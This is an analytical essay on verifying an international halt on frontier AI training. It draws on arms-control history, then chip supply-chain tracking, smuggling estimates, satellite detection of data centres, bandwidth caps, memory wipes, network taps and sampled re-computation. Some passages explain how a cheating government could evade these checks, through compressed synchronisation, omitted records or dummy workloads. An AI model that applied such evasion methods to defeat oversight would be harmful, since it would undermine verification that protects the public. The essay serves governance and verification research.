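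On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* published details of the arms shipments from Russia and of an agreement to build military aircraft there, as Frank McDonough recounts in *The Weimar Years*, excerpted in Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024). On 16 December the politician Philipp Scheidemann told the German parliament about the cooperation with the Soviet army, according to The Weimar Republic's *December 1926*. He also accused army leaders of evading the limit of 100,000 men.

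The exposure changed almost nothing. Between the article and the speech, the Allies signed a protocol to withdraw their inspectors, who left on 31 January 1927, according to the notes to the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*. A British member of the commission later said the Allies had agreed to withdraw in return for the Locarno Pact, which had reconciled Germany with its western neighbours in 1925. The commission's last report stated that Germany had never intended to disarm. The Lipetsk school stayed open until 1933. Hitler announced the air force in March 1935, then exaggerated its strength by parading transport planes painted to look like bombers. British analysts who had accepted low estimates for years switched to inflated ones within months.

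### The CIA's shellfish toxin

No foreign inspectors checked whether the United States carried out Nixon's order to destroy its biological weapons and toxins. The CIA kept its stock at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, and only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the project. According to testimony in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of a Senate inquiry, a CIA branch chief kept 11 grams of shellfish toxin by moving it to a CIA laboratory in Washington. It had been so costly and difficult to isolate that he saw no sense in destroying it. When his own chief told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's material, he passed on the instruction but left out the toxin.

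He and the project officer told nobody above them. Richard Helms, the director at the time, recalled giving clear instructions, but the branch chief testified that he had never heard of an order from Helms or his deputy to destroy the stock. The toxin stayed for five years in a vault about 8 feet by 10. In 1975 a later director, William Colby, told employees to report anything questionable in the agency's past. An officer who had not worked directly on the project mentioned Fort Detrick, and a search found the vials. The vials held enough toxin to kill thousands of people, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

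### Agreements whose checks worked

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed that year, limited long-range nuclear weapons. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors visited a limited number of declared sites each year and mostly counted and measured what they found. They stayed permanently at a few missile factories. They could examine any vehicle or container big enough to hold a missile (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*).

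Countries relied on their own satellites and spies, not inspectors, to look for secret sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews 50 years of nuclear agreements and reports that the strongest verification system of each type has had no known major failure and caught the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. One was a banned Russian missile, which American intelligence detected after INF inspections ended in 2001.

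Missiles suit this kind of checking because they are large, they have few civilian counterparts, and engineers have to test them in flights that radar can track from far away. The checks still depended on both governments' consent, and Russia stopped inspections under the last of these treaties, New START, in 2022.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs but did not breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it dismantled them before joining in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme only in March 1993. The IAEA then had to establish that no bomb-grade uranium was missing. Its inspectors compared the declared stock with years of operating records from the enrichment plant, and the government let them visit other sites on request. They found no sign that any was missing. The case shows how a government can help inspectors confirm its claims, but it offers little evidence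 about whether they could catch a government that did not cooperate.

| Case | Inspectors | Disguise | Time hidden | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | None | Civilian biotechnology | About 14 years of treaty breach | A defector in 1989 |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | Twice a year, at declared areas | A lawful research centre and ordinary factories | About 9 years | Defeat in war, then wide inspections |
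| German rearmament | Anywhere in Germany, until 1927 | An airline, a flying school and a base abroad | About 4 years for the Soviet link | A newspaper and a member of parliament |
| CIA toxin | None | A little-used vault | 5 years | A colleague's tip |
| INF and START missiles | Regular visits, permanent at some factories | Little available | No major breach known during inspections | Not applicable |
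| South African bombs | Wide access and production records | Secret sites, before joining the treaty | Until 1993, after dismantling | The government's own disclosure |

### What decided the outcomes

Governments could best hide cheating when the forbidden work looked like lawful work. A fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a flying school can train airline pilots or fighter pilots, so an outsider needed to know what the staff intended. Iraq's cover was weaker because a transformer factory has no use for that much electricity, and a long-range missile program has hardly any cover.

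The rules about where inspectors could go mattered more than the inspectors themselves. Germany received more than 33,000 inspections but moved its air training abroad. Iraq admitted the IAEA to its reactors but enriched uranium elsewhere. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under full IAEA inspection, although Iraq's crash project comes close. Pushing cheating away from inspected sites has some value, because building a second, secret supply chain takes time and money. But clean results from declared sites are poor evidence that a whole country is complying.

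A voting rule could also weaken inspections. In 1923 the Allies changed their inspection commission in Germany from majority voting to unanimity, and UNIDIR reports that the commission's work slowed considerably once British officers had a veto. MIRI's draft treaty would give the United States and China a similar veto over challenge inspections.

Large facilities did not always give a secret programme away. Tarmiya was visible, but until 1991 nobody outside Iraq had worked out what it was for. Thorne concluded that inspectors should not rule out a method just because richer countries had given it up. A large workforce did not guarantee an early leak either. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, but produced no high-level defector for 14 years after the convention took effect. When insiders did talk, they supplied information that photographs could not. Baker thinks the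 IAEA still relies on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites, and can't replace them.

### Violations that nobody has found

All four violations are known because something exposed them, so they can't show how often governments cheat without being caught. If a secret programme had a 5 per cent chance of exposure each year, about half of programmes would still be secret after 14 years, the time between the biological convention's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. If the chance were 20 per cent, only about 4 per cent would still be secret.

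The same problem distorts what people conclude about detection methods. Defectors appear often in the record partly because a programme without one is less likely to be discovered. The known part of a programme may also be the part that leaks most easily. In an earlier article on the Soviet case, Zilinskas pointed out that defectors and other insiders had described only the supposedly civilian side, while the larger and more important military side stayed secret. Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the military planned to use the weapons. Leitenberg could not say whether the three closed laboratories were still doing offensive work.

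Countries that were opened to inspection for unrelated reasons provide a fairer sample. Iraq was inspected in 1991 because it had invaded Kuwait, and inspectors found a large secret programme. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no active one. These cases are too few to give a rate of cheating, but they show that inspected states neither always comply nor always cheat.

Baker's finding of no known major failures also deserves more trust for some weapons than for others. A state that secretly built a nuclear arsenal would probably test it or threaten somebody with it eventually, and a new missile needs flight tests. A stock of anthrax could stay hidden in a freezer for decades. A covert AI system would fall somewhere in between. If a government used it to break codes or design weapons, its rivals might see the results but credit them to good spies or clever engineers.

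### What carries over to AI

A secret training run would be easy to disguise, because every large country would still be running existing models in data centres with the same chips and staff with the same skills. In this respect AI is much closer to biology than to missiles. Chips can be counted, as bomb material can, but uranium and plutonium emit radiation that inspectors can measure, while a chip gives no comparable sign of what it has been computing.

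Baker is fairly optimistic, arguing that with preparation, checking large-scale AI training could become no harder than the nuclear verification that states have already managed. This would include developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and starting early with an incomplete system of checks that governments could tighten later. He notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. That history is encouraging about whether governments will agree to stronger checks, but less so about when, because the IAEA gained much of its power to look for undeclared sites only after Iraq had shown the need for it. That delay was tolerable because Iraq still had no bomb after nine years.

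An AI project could move much faster. In the five years that the toxin sat in its vault, 23,000 H100s could complete 18 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Discovery after 5 or 14 years would come too late to prevent such runs. A halt needs checks that detect violations within months, and none of the four violations came to light that quickly.

Cheating abroad would also be easier. The German army needed false discharges, disguised aircraft and its own customs office to train pilots in Russia, whereas an engineer can operate chips in another country remotely. A secret AI project would need far fewer people than Biopreparat did, perhaps a few hundred, so there would be fewer potential defectors. The finished model would also be easy to hide, because a trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. An official who thought it senseless to delete something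 so expensive could keep a copy, though he would still need many chips to use it.

Iraq's mistake at Tarmiya is the most useful precedent for a verifier, because power use could also expose a secret AI project. A cluster of 23,000 H100s draws about 30 megawatts including cooling, far more than a warehouse or an office block would need. Power use would not reveal a project hidden inside a declared data centre, where verifiers would already expect it to be high.

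## Finding chips and data centres a government has not declared

A covert state project outside declared data centres would need undeclared capacity, meaning AI chips and data centres that a party has not reported to the others. Verifiers can look for it by tracking chips from the factory to their owners and working out how many are missing, or by searching for buildings with the power and cooling that thousands of chips need. Tracking can show that chips are missing but not where they are, and a suspicious building may have another use, such as a paper mill.

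In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, divide the control of AI hardware into watching known chips, making sure new chips go to known sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. The eight proposals they reviewed focus mostly on watching known chips. As the computation needed for a violation shrinks, they expect the search for undeclared chips to be the first of the three to fail. If that search fails, inspectors will be monitoring only the chips that a government chooses to declare.

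### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are the easier part, because the supply chain that starts with ASML's machines depends on only a few companies. TSMC fabricates about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory. MIRI adds that most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

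Inspectors could track the components that pass through these plants. MIRI suggests installing cameras, counting components at successive stages of production and confirming that the plants dispose of defective parts. Inspectors could also check one supplier's records against another's. An H100, for example, uses five stacks of memory. If memory makers had shipped 5 million stacks for such chips and the packaging plants reported only 900,000 finished chips, those chips would account for 4.5 million stacks, and inspectors would want to know what had happened to the other 500,000.

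Koopmanschap and Barten expect this kind of tracking to work even with a low training cap, because inspectors follow every chip individually. As a last resort, governments could halt chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. If they are right, a cheating government's hidden stock could not grow much after a halt began, and verifiers would be looking for chips made before the halt.

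That holds only if inspectors can enter every relevant factory, including those in China. China is trying to copy each step of the supply chain, and Huawei already sells its own AI chips, called Ascend. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's best chip has roughly half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

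A verifier that lost track of even four per cent of Nvidia's output would miss 40,000 H100-equivalents for every million that Nvidia makes, and Nvidia makes millions a year. With 40,000, a secret project could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two to three months. Inspectors in China would probably learn most from the memory plants, because memory limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can finish.

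### Counting the chips already sold

Factory inspections come too late to count chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI publishes the best public count of those chips. Its *Methodology* for chip ownership estimates sales mainly from chip makers' reported revenue and average prices, then divides the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. In January 2024, for instance, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100. Epoch AI put total Hopper sales that year at about 2.7 million, so Meta would have bought roughly one in eight.

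Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. The figures appear to be H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

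This limit is very loose, and the accounts behind it aren't precise. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent (*Changelog*, 2026). A treaty body could demand the manufacturers' own sales records and should do much better than outsiders reading earnings reports. But an error of 1 per cent in a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would still leave 200,000 of them unaccounted for.

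The count is weakest on who holds China's chips, which an American verifier would most want to know. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group, without saying which company or agency has them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers. It also expresses hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate. If it does, verification could achieve more than the public figures suggest, but nobody outside the government can tell how much more.

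Knowing who owns a chip isn't enough to know where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes chips to the cloud company that owns them, even if an AI developer rents them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. A government ministry could therefore be using chips that are listed under a reputable company.

Verifying a treaty would require establishing where each chip is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could start immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must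 be less than 150 kilometres away. This method works only if the government holding the chip can't learn the secret key inside it, and Scher and Thiergart think it would probably need more secure hardware than exists now.

They would rather track chips than rely on detecting secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training a single model across many sites, which makes the size of any one building matter less.

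### What smuggling reveals

American export controls have already tested how well chips can be tracked. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

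Epoch AI based this figure on two estimates, one from the export side and one from the Chinese side. For the first, it added up the smuggling alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of them from one American indictment over $2.5 billion of servers. It then lowered that total to account for false or overstated allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the volume each handled and got about 700,000.

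The export-side estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI used a median of 25 per cent, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10 to 80 per cent. If investigators had confirmed 200,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent. Two earlier estimates are lower but compatible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, and an analyst at ChinaTalk put the total for 2024 and 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement provides less support. The ChinaTalk figure started from the CNAS one, and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. CNAS (2025) drew partly on 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, data that it called patchy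 and probably unreliable.

Customs records can also point to smuggled chips. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, a tiny part of the suspected trade, but C4ADS warned that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

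Comparing a physical count with import records can show how many chips are unaccounted for. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The whereabouts of the other 50,000 are in dispute, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China. Under a halt, a gap of that size would be a strong reason for an inspection.

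Chip smuggling has been hard to prevent but somewhat easier to detect. Hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents got past the controls of the country whose companies designed them. Outsiders could still estimate the number to within a factor of two or three, although their report came out four months after the end of the period it covered. But the smugglers were mostly private traders who had to advertise for customers, and journalists could find them through the same advertisements. A government moving chips between its own agencies would not need to advertise.

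China could also declare its smuggled chips when it joined a halt. But the United States would have trouble checking the declaration, because the manufacturers' records would show many of those chips as sold to buyers in other countries. If China declared 400,000 smuggled chips, American officials could not tell whether that was all of them or well under half.

### Looking for the buildings

A large AI data centre looks different from a warehouse in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database lists the identifying features: cooling equipment outside the buildings or on the roofs, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, while sharper commercial images show individual cooling fans. In the United States, developers also need air-quality permits for diesel generators,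 and the applications often contain blueprints.

Epoch AI's researchers can estimate a site's power use from its cooling equipment. They identify the type of cooler, count the units and fans, and look up how much heat such equipment can remove. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. They think 80 per cent of their estimates of the power a site's computers use are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

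The method also works in China, at least on sites that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and estimates of chip efficiency to put a data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice what an H100 server draws per chip. A secret project that relied on Chinese chips would therefore need about twice the power and cooling for the same computation, which would make it easier to see.

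Public tracking of AI data centres has improved quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. By 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that it had located 46 per cent of global AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The earlier figure was apparently low partly because a small research group was looking mainly for very large sites and mainly in the United States. Most of the capacity it has not found is presumably not being hidden. Epoch AI still misses many data centres below 100 megawatts, and it has trouble with some Amazon buildings that have no obvious cooling fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

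Thermal satellite images may help, because heat can show whether a finished building is running, which an ordinary photograph often can't. SatVu, a British satellite company, sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres, taken by day or night, and says a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK.

### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller facilities are much harder to find, mainly because their cooling looks ordinary. A 10-megawatt facility can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only about 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with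 43 per cent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 needs only air conditioners of a kind that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have.

The direct evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is much thinner than this reasoning. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to judge from satellite images whether a site is a data centre. In his test, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

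Four misses are too few to show where detection fails. A program that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four out of four about 6 per cent of the time. The test also included no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the limit could lie anywhere in that range, or below it with a better program. The perfect score above 10 megawatts is uncertain too. If it came from 20 sites, for example, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities.

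They also give no false-alarm rate, which anyone searching a whole country would need to know. If a program wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million buildings, analysts would have to rule out 10,000 buildings.

Electricity records could shorten that list. Unlike an office, a data centre draws a high, steady load day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is few enough to check one by one. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone has 137 large crypto mines. A search for data centres as small as 100 kilowatts would also have to sort through millions of ordinary businesses.

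Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have already used electricity consumption to question China's reported economic growth. A verifier could similarly compare a region's consumption with its declared data centres and known factories. But the suspected government may control the utility that keeps the records. The government can also bar foreign aircraft from flying overhead, although it can't keep satellites away. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Their more hopeful conclusions about tracking and power records therefore assume cooperation that a cheating government might only pretend to give.

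People are the other source of evidence. A data centre needs builders, electricians and technicians, and a network of small sites needs somebody to visit them all. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that no government running a secret network of tens of thousands of sites could be sure that every technician would keep quiet. That seems right for a network that large, although the Soviet biological weapons programme kept a large workforce quiet for years. A single site of 10,000 chips would need far fewer staff.

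Rewards might encourage some whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and once awarded three people a total of $83 million. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar payments for reports of undeclared AI facilities. They also favour regular interviews with staff, because a government determined to cheat might stop employees from contacting the verifiers. Rewards would probably be more likely to persuade a contractor who travels abroad than an engineer whose family lives under the government he would be exposing.

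All these limits apply to facilities that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, with active concealment, outsiders could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They stress that the range is very uncertain. Epoch AI uses a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, so a 100-megawatt site would cost about $3.8 billion.

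### How much a hidden stock could train

How much these gaps matter depends on what a project could do with the chips it could hide. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak in the 16-bit number format. Ten thousand of them would perform 4 × 10^18 a second and reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's draft, in about three days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or about 290 days.

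| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs if nobody hides the site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually heavy cooling for the building | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
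| 100,000 | 100 MW | Extensive cooling, generators, a substation | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 500 MW | The same on a much larger scale | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 58 days |

These times are for a single run in which nothing goes wrong, and a real project would also need chips for experiments and failed attempts. But Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which roughly double an H100's peak speed, so a skilled team might finish sooner.

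The table suggests that a search for buildings cannot enforce MIRI's cap. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, well below the size that outsiders can reliably recognise, would exceed the cap in a month. The search is much more useful for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, because a project would need 100,000 H100-equivalents to reach it within a year, and anything that large is hard to hide. A facility at the limit of detection would need most of a year to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP. That might be long enough for an informant or a better satellite image to expose it, but past cases give little reason to expect exposure within a year.

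A member of MIRI's governance team who worked on the draft guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring altogether, though he stresses that nobody knows. With Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million worldwide, his range implies that verifiers would find between 97.5 and 99.95 per cent of the world's chips. Public researchers have traced 78 per cent to an owner and located about half. Governments would do better because they could use inspectors, sales records and spies, but his guess still assumes a very thorough search.

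At the low end of his range, with 10,000 chips, a covert state project could break MIRI's cap more than a hundred times a year, but a single run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days. At the high end, with 500,000 chips, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 58 days. It would first have to get the chips into one place or link them together, and verifiers could look for signs of either. MIRI's draft would allow an inspection within 24 hours when credible concerns arose.

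He expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall over time, because chips fail with age and use and monitoring would keep uncovering hidden ones. Both reasons are plausible, but he knows of no good estimate of how fast chips wear out. If a tenth of them failed each year, a hidden stock of 500,000 would shrink to about 295,000 after five years, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 98 days instead of 58. The decline would do little good if better algorithms reduced the computation needed in the meantime.

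He thinks the number left would probably be too small to be a major concern, but admits this is hard to predict. The lower half of his range supports this view better than the upper half. He also made the guess when there were far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock has kept growing at that rate since the end of 2025, it is now about 50 million H100-equivalents. A search that missed 2.5 per cent of them would leave about 1.3 million, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

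## Checking what declared chips are computing

Declared data centres would keep running under a halt and would hold most of the world's AI computing power. The chips that answer users' questions can also train a new model. If the world now has about 50 million H100-equivalents, 1 per cent is 500,000, which matches the highest guess for the number that would escape monitoring altogether. A government might therefore gain as much by diverting a small share of its declared chips as by hiding others. Chip-use verification means checking what declared chips are computing, or that they are switched off. To be useful, it must detect small diversions inside very large sites.

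### Switching chips off

The bluntest method is to cut the power. An inspector needs a meter on the supply cable and a camera on the racks, and learns little beyond the number of chips and the layout of the building. This gives nearly complete proof that the chips are idle, since a chip can't compute without electricity, and it requires no new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten make it the fallback for every other method. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the operator would power the group down and inspectors would monitor that it stayed off. As a last resort, the operator would shut down the whole site, which it could do from a single point. This fallback is a large part of why they expect control of declared chips to work even under a very low training cap.

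The fallback works only if governments are willing to use it. Scher and Thiergart warn that a complete shutdown could sacrifice a great deal of wealth or disrupt critical services that depend on AI. A government whose hospitals relied on the chips would resist a shutdown whether or not it was cheating, and its rivals might hesitate to demand one over an ambiguous reading. Inspectors would also have to stay, because a large site could break MIRI's cap within hours of being switched back on. Shutdown seems most useful for chips that a country no longer needs once it stops training new models.

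### Limiting the links between chips

When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange corrections to its weights, whereas chips that serve users mostly send out text. Inspectors can exploit this difference by capping the speed of the links from each rack, a cabinet that may hold dozens of chips. If a model has a trillion weights and each correction takes one byte, a full set of corrections is a terabyte. A rack would need about 28 hours to send one set through a link limited to 10 megabytes a second, and an ordinary training run exchanges many thousands of sets. The same link could carry about 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) a second at four bytes each, which is probably enough for a rack that answers users.

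MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has built a prototype that uses a programmable network card to limit the bandwidth of a single tray of chips. The inspector sees how much data moves but not the data itself, so the operator reveals little beyond how busy its machines are. The inspector can conclude only that the chips could not have trained a large model in the ordinary way.

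Some less common training methods, which are improving, let each group of chips work alone for a while and then exchange a compressed summary. If compression shrank the terabyte a hundredfold, sending it would take 17 minutes instead of 28 hours. A cheater who synchronised racks every few hours would then lose little time to the bandwidth limit, though the resulting model might be worse.

Regular memory wipes would make secret training harder, because a rack could not build up a model over several weeks. To wipe a machine's memory, the inspector sends it a starting number, from which the machine computes enough filler data to occupy its whole memory. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations and allows too little time to recompute them. A machine that answers correctly must have been storing the filler, so it had almost no room for anything else.

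Amodo's published tests of this idea have had mixed results. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey, reports that the team first cleared more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer. They then scaled up measurements from a server with Nvidia's H200 chips to estimate how long it would take to wipe a tray of the newer GB200. They estimated 43 minutes for the tray's working memory, but about 24 hours with its disks included. A disk advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second had averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. The post corrects an earlier version, whose results had left out part of a security requirement.

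A daily wipe that takes 43 minutes would take up 3 per cent of the chips' time, which an operator might accept, but one that takes 24 hours would leave no time for work. Data centres could keep disks outside the monitored racks, but Amodo has not yet worked out such a design.

### Measuring power and traffic

Inspectors can also infer what chips are doing from outside, by measuring their power use and network activity. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while during inference it varies with user demand. MIRI suggests that if an operator first lets inspectors watch some sample jobs, they can learn which patterns go with harmless work. Ordinary instruments can show when a site is busy and perhaps how large its models are, without exposing code or customer data.

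This kind of classification gives a probability, and it may become less reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that it can currently tell training from inference, but warns that the two may come to look more alike. Post-training already blurs them, because a model often generates many answers and learns from the best ones, so much of the work is inference. A cheat could also run dummy calculations to even out a suspicious pattern of activity. MIRI concedes that it is difficult to make indirect methods robust against an operator who is trying to fool them.

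Network taps give a more detailed record. A tap copies the traffic on a cable. On optical fibre, a simple splitter can do this by diverting some of the light. Cankaya, in *Research Note* (last updated in April 2026), proposes that the tap compute a hash of each message, a short code that changes if anyone alters the message but does not reveal its contents. The inspector would receive the hashes, the times and some routing information, and the operator would keep the messages in case the inspector later asked to check one.

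Cankaya estimates that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price. Tapping the much faster optical links inside it would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, and inspectors would probably have to sample that traffic. For a 100-megawatt site costing $3.8 billion, that is under $380,000 for the outside links and about $8 million to $57 million for the inside ones.

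The parts exist, and stock exchanges already use fast network taps, but nobody has shown that a complete system works in a frontier data centre. The short copper cables inside a rack are especially hard to tap. Doing so would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and would take at least a year to reach production. Until then, the chips within a rack could communicate unobserved, although a single rack has too few chips to train a frontier model quickly.

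### Re-running samples of the declared work

A tap shows that data moved, but not which program produced it. An inspector can check the program by having part of the work repeated. The operator records every job, including the program, the model's weights, the input, the output and the random numbers used. It immediately sends the inspector a hash of each segment of the record, which fixes the contents without disclosing them. Later the inspector picks segments at random, the operator supplies the data behind them, and trusted machines repeat the computation. If the results differ, the record was false. The inspector must receive the hashes before choosing the segments, because an operator who knew the sample in advance could make sure those segments were accurate.

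Suppose a fraction f of the recorded segments is illicit and the inspector checks s segments at random. The chance that all of them are legitimate is (1 − f)^s, so the chance of catching the operator is 1 − (1 − f)^s. If 1 per cent of the segments are illicit and the inspector checks 300, the chance of catching the operator is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent.

The table shows what a site with 100,000 H100s could achieve by using different shares of its computing power illicitly, under the same assumptions about chip speed as for hidden sites.

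| Illicit share of the work | Equivalent number of H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Segments for a 95% chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 3 days | 29 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 29 days | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 290 days | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 8 years | about 30,000 |

The number of segments inspectors need to check depends on the illicit share, not the size of the site, so a huge data centre requires no more samples than a small one. Checking them also takes little computing. If a segment is one minute's work by an eight-chip server, checking 300 segments takes five hours of one server's time. A site with 100,000 chips has 12,500 such servers, which work nine million server-hours in a month, so checking even 30,000 segments would take a negligible share of that time. But inspectors have to draw enough segments before the illicit run finishes, which in the top row means within three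 days.

#### Work that is missing from the record

These odds assume that the record covers everything the chips did. If an operator uses a tenth of the chips for secret training and leaves that work out, the record contains no illicit segments, so f is zero and the inspector could re-run the entire record without finding anything. The operator could also overstate how long the honest jobs took and use the spare time for secret training.

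Inspectors therefore have to show that the declared jobs add up to all the work the chips could have done. Power meters can help, but only as accurately as inspectors can convert power use into computation. Lucid Computing, a startup running one of the current pilots, is aiming for an error of at most 10 per cent. At the site with 100,000 chips, a 10 per cent error could hide the work of 10,000 of them, however many segments the inspector re-ran.

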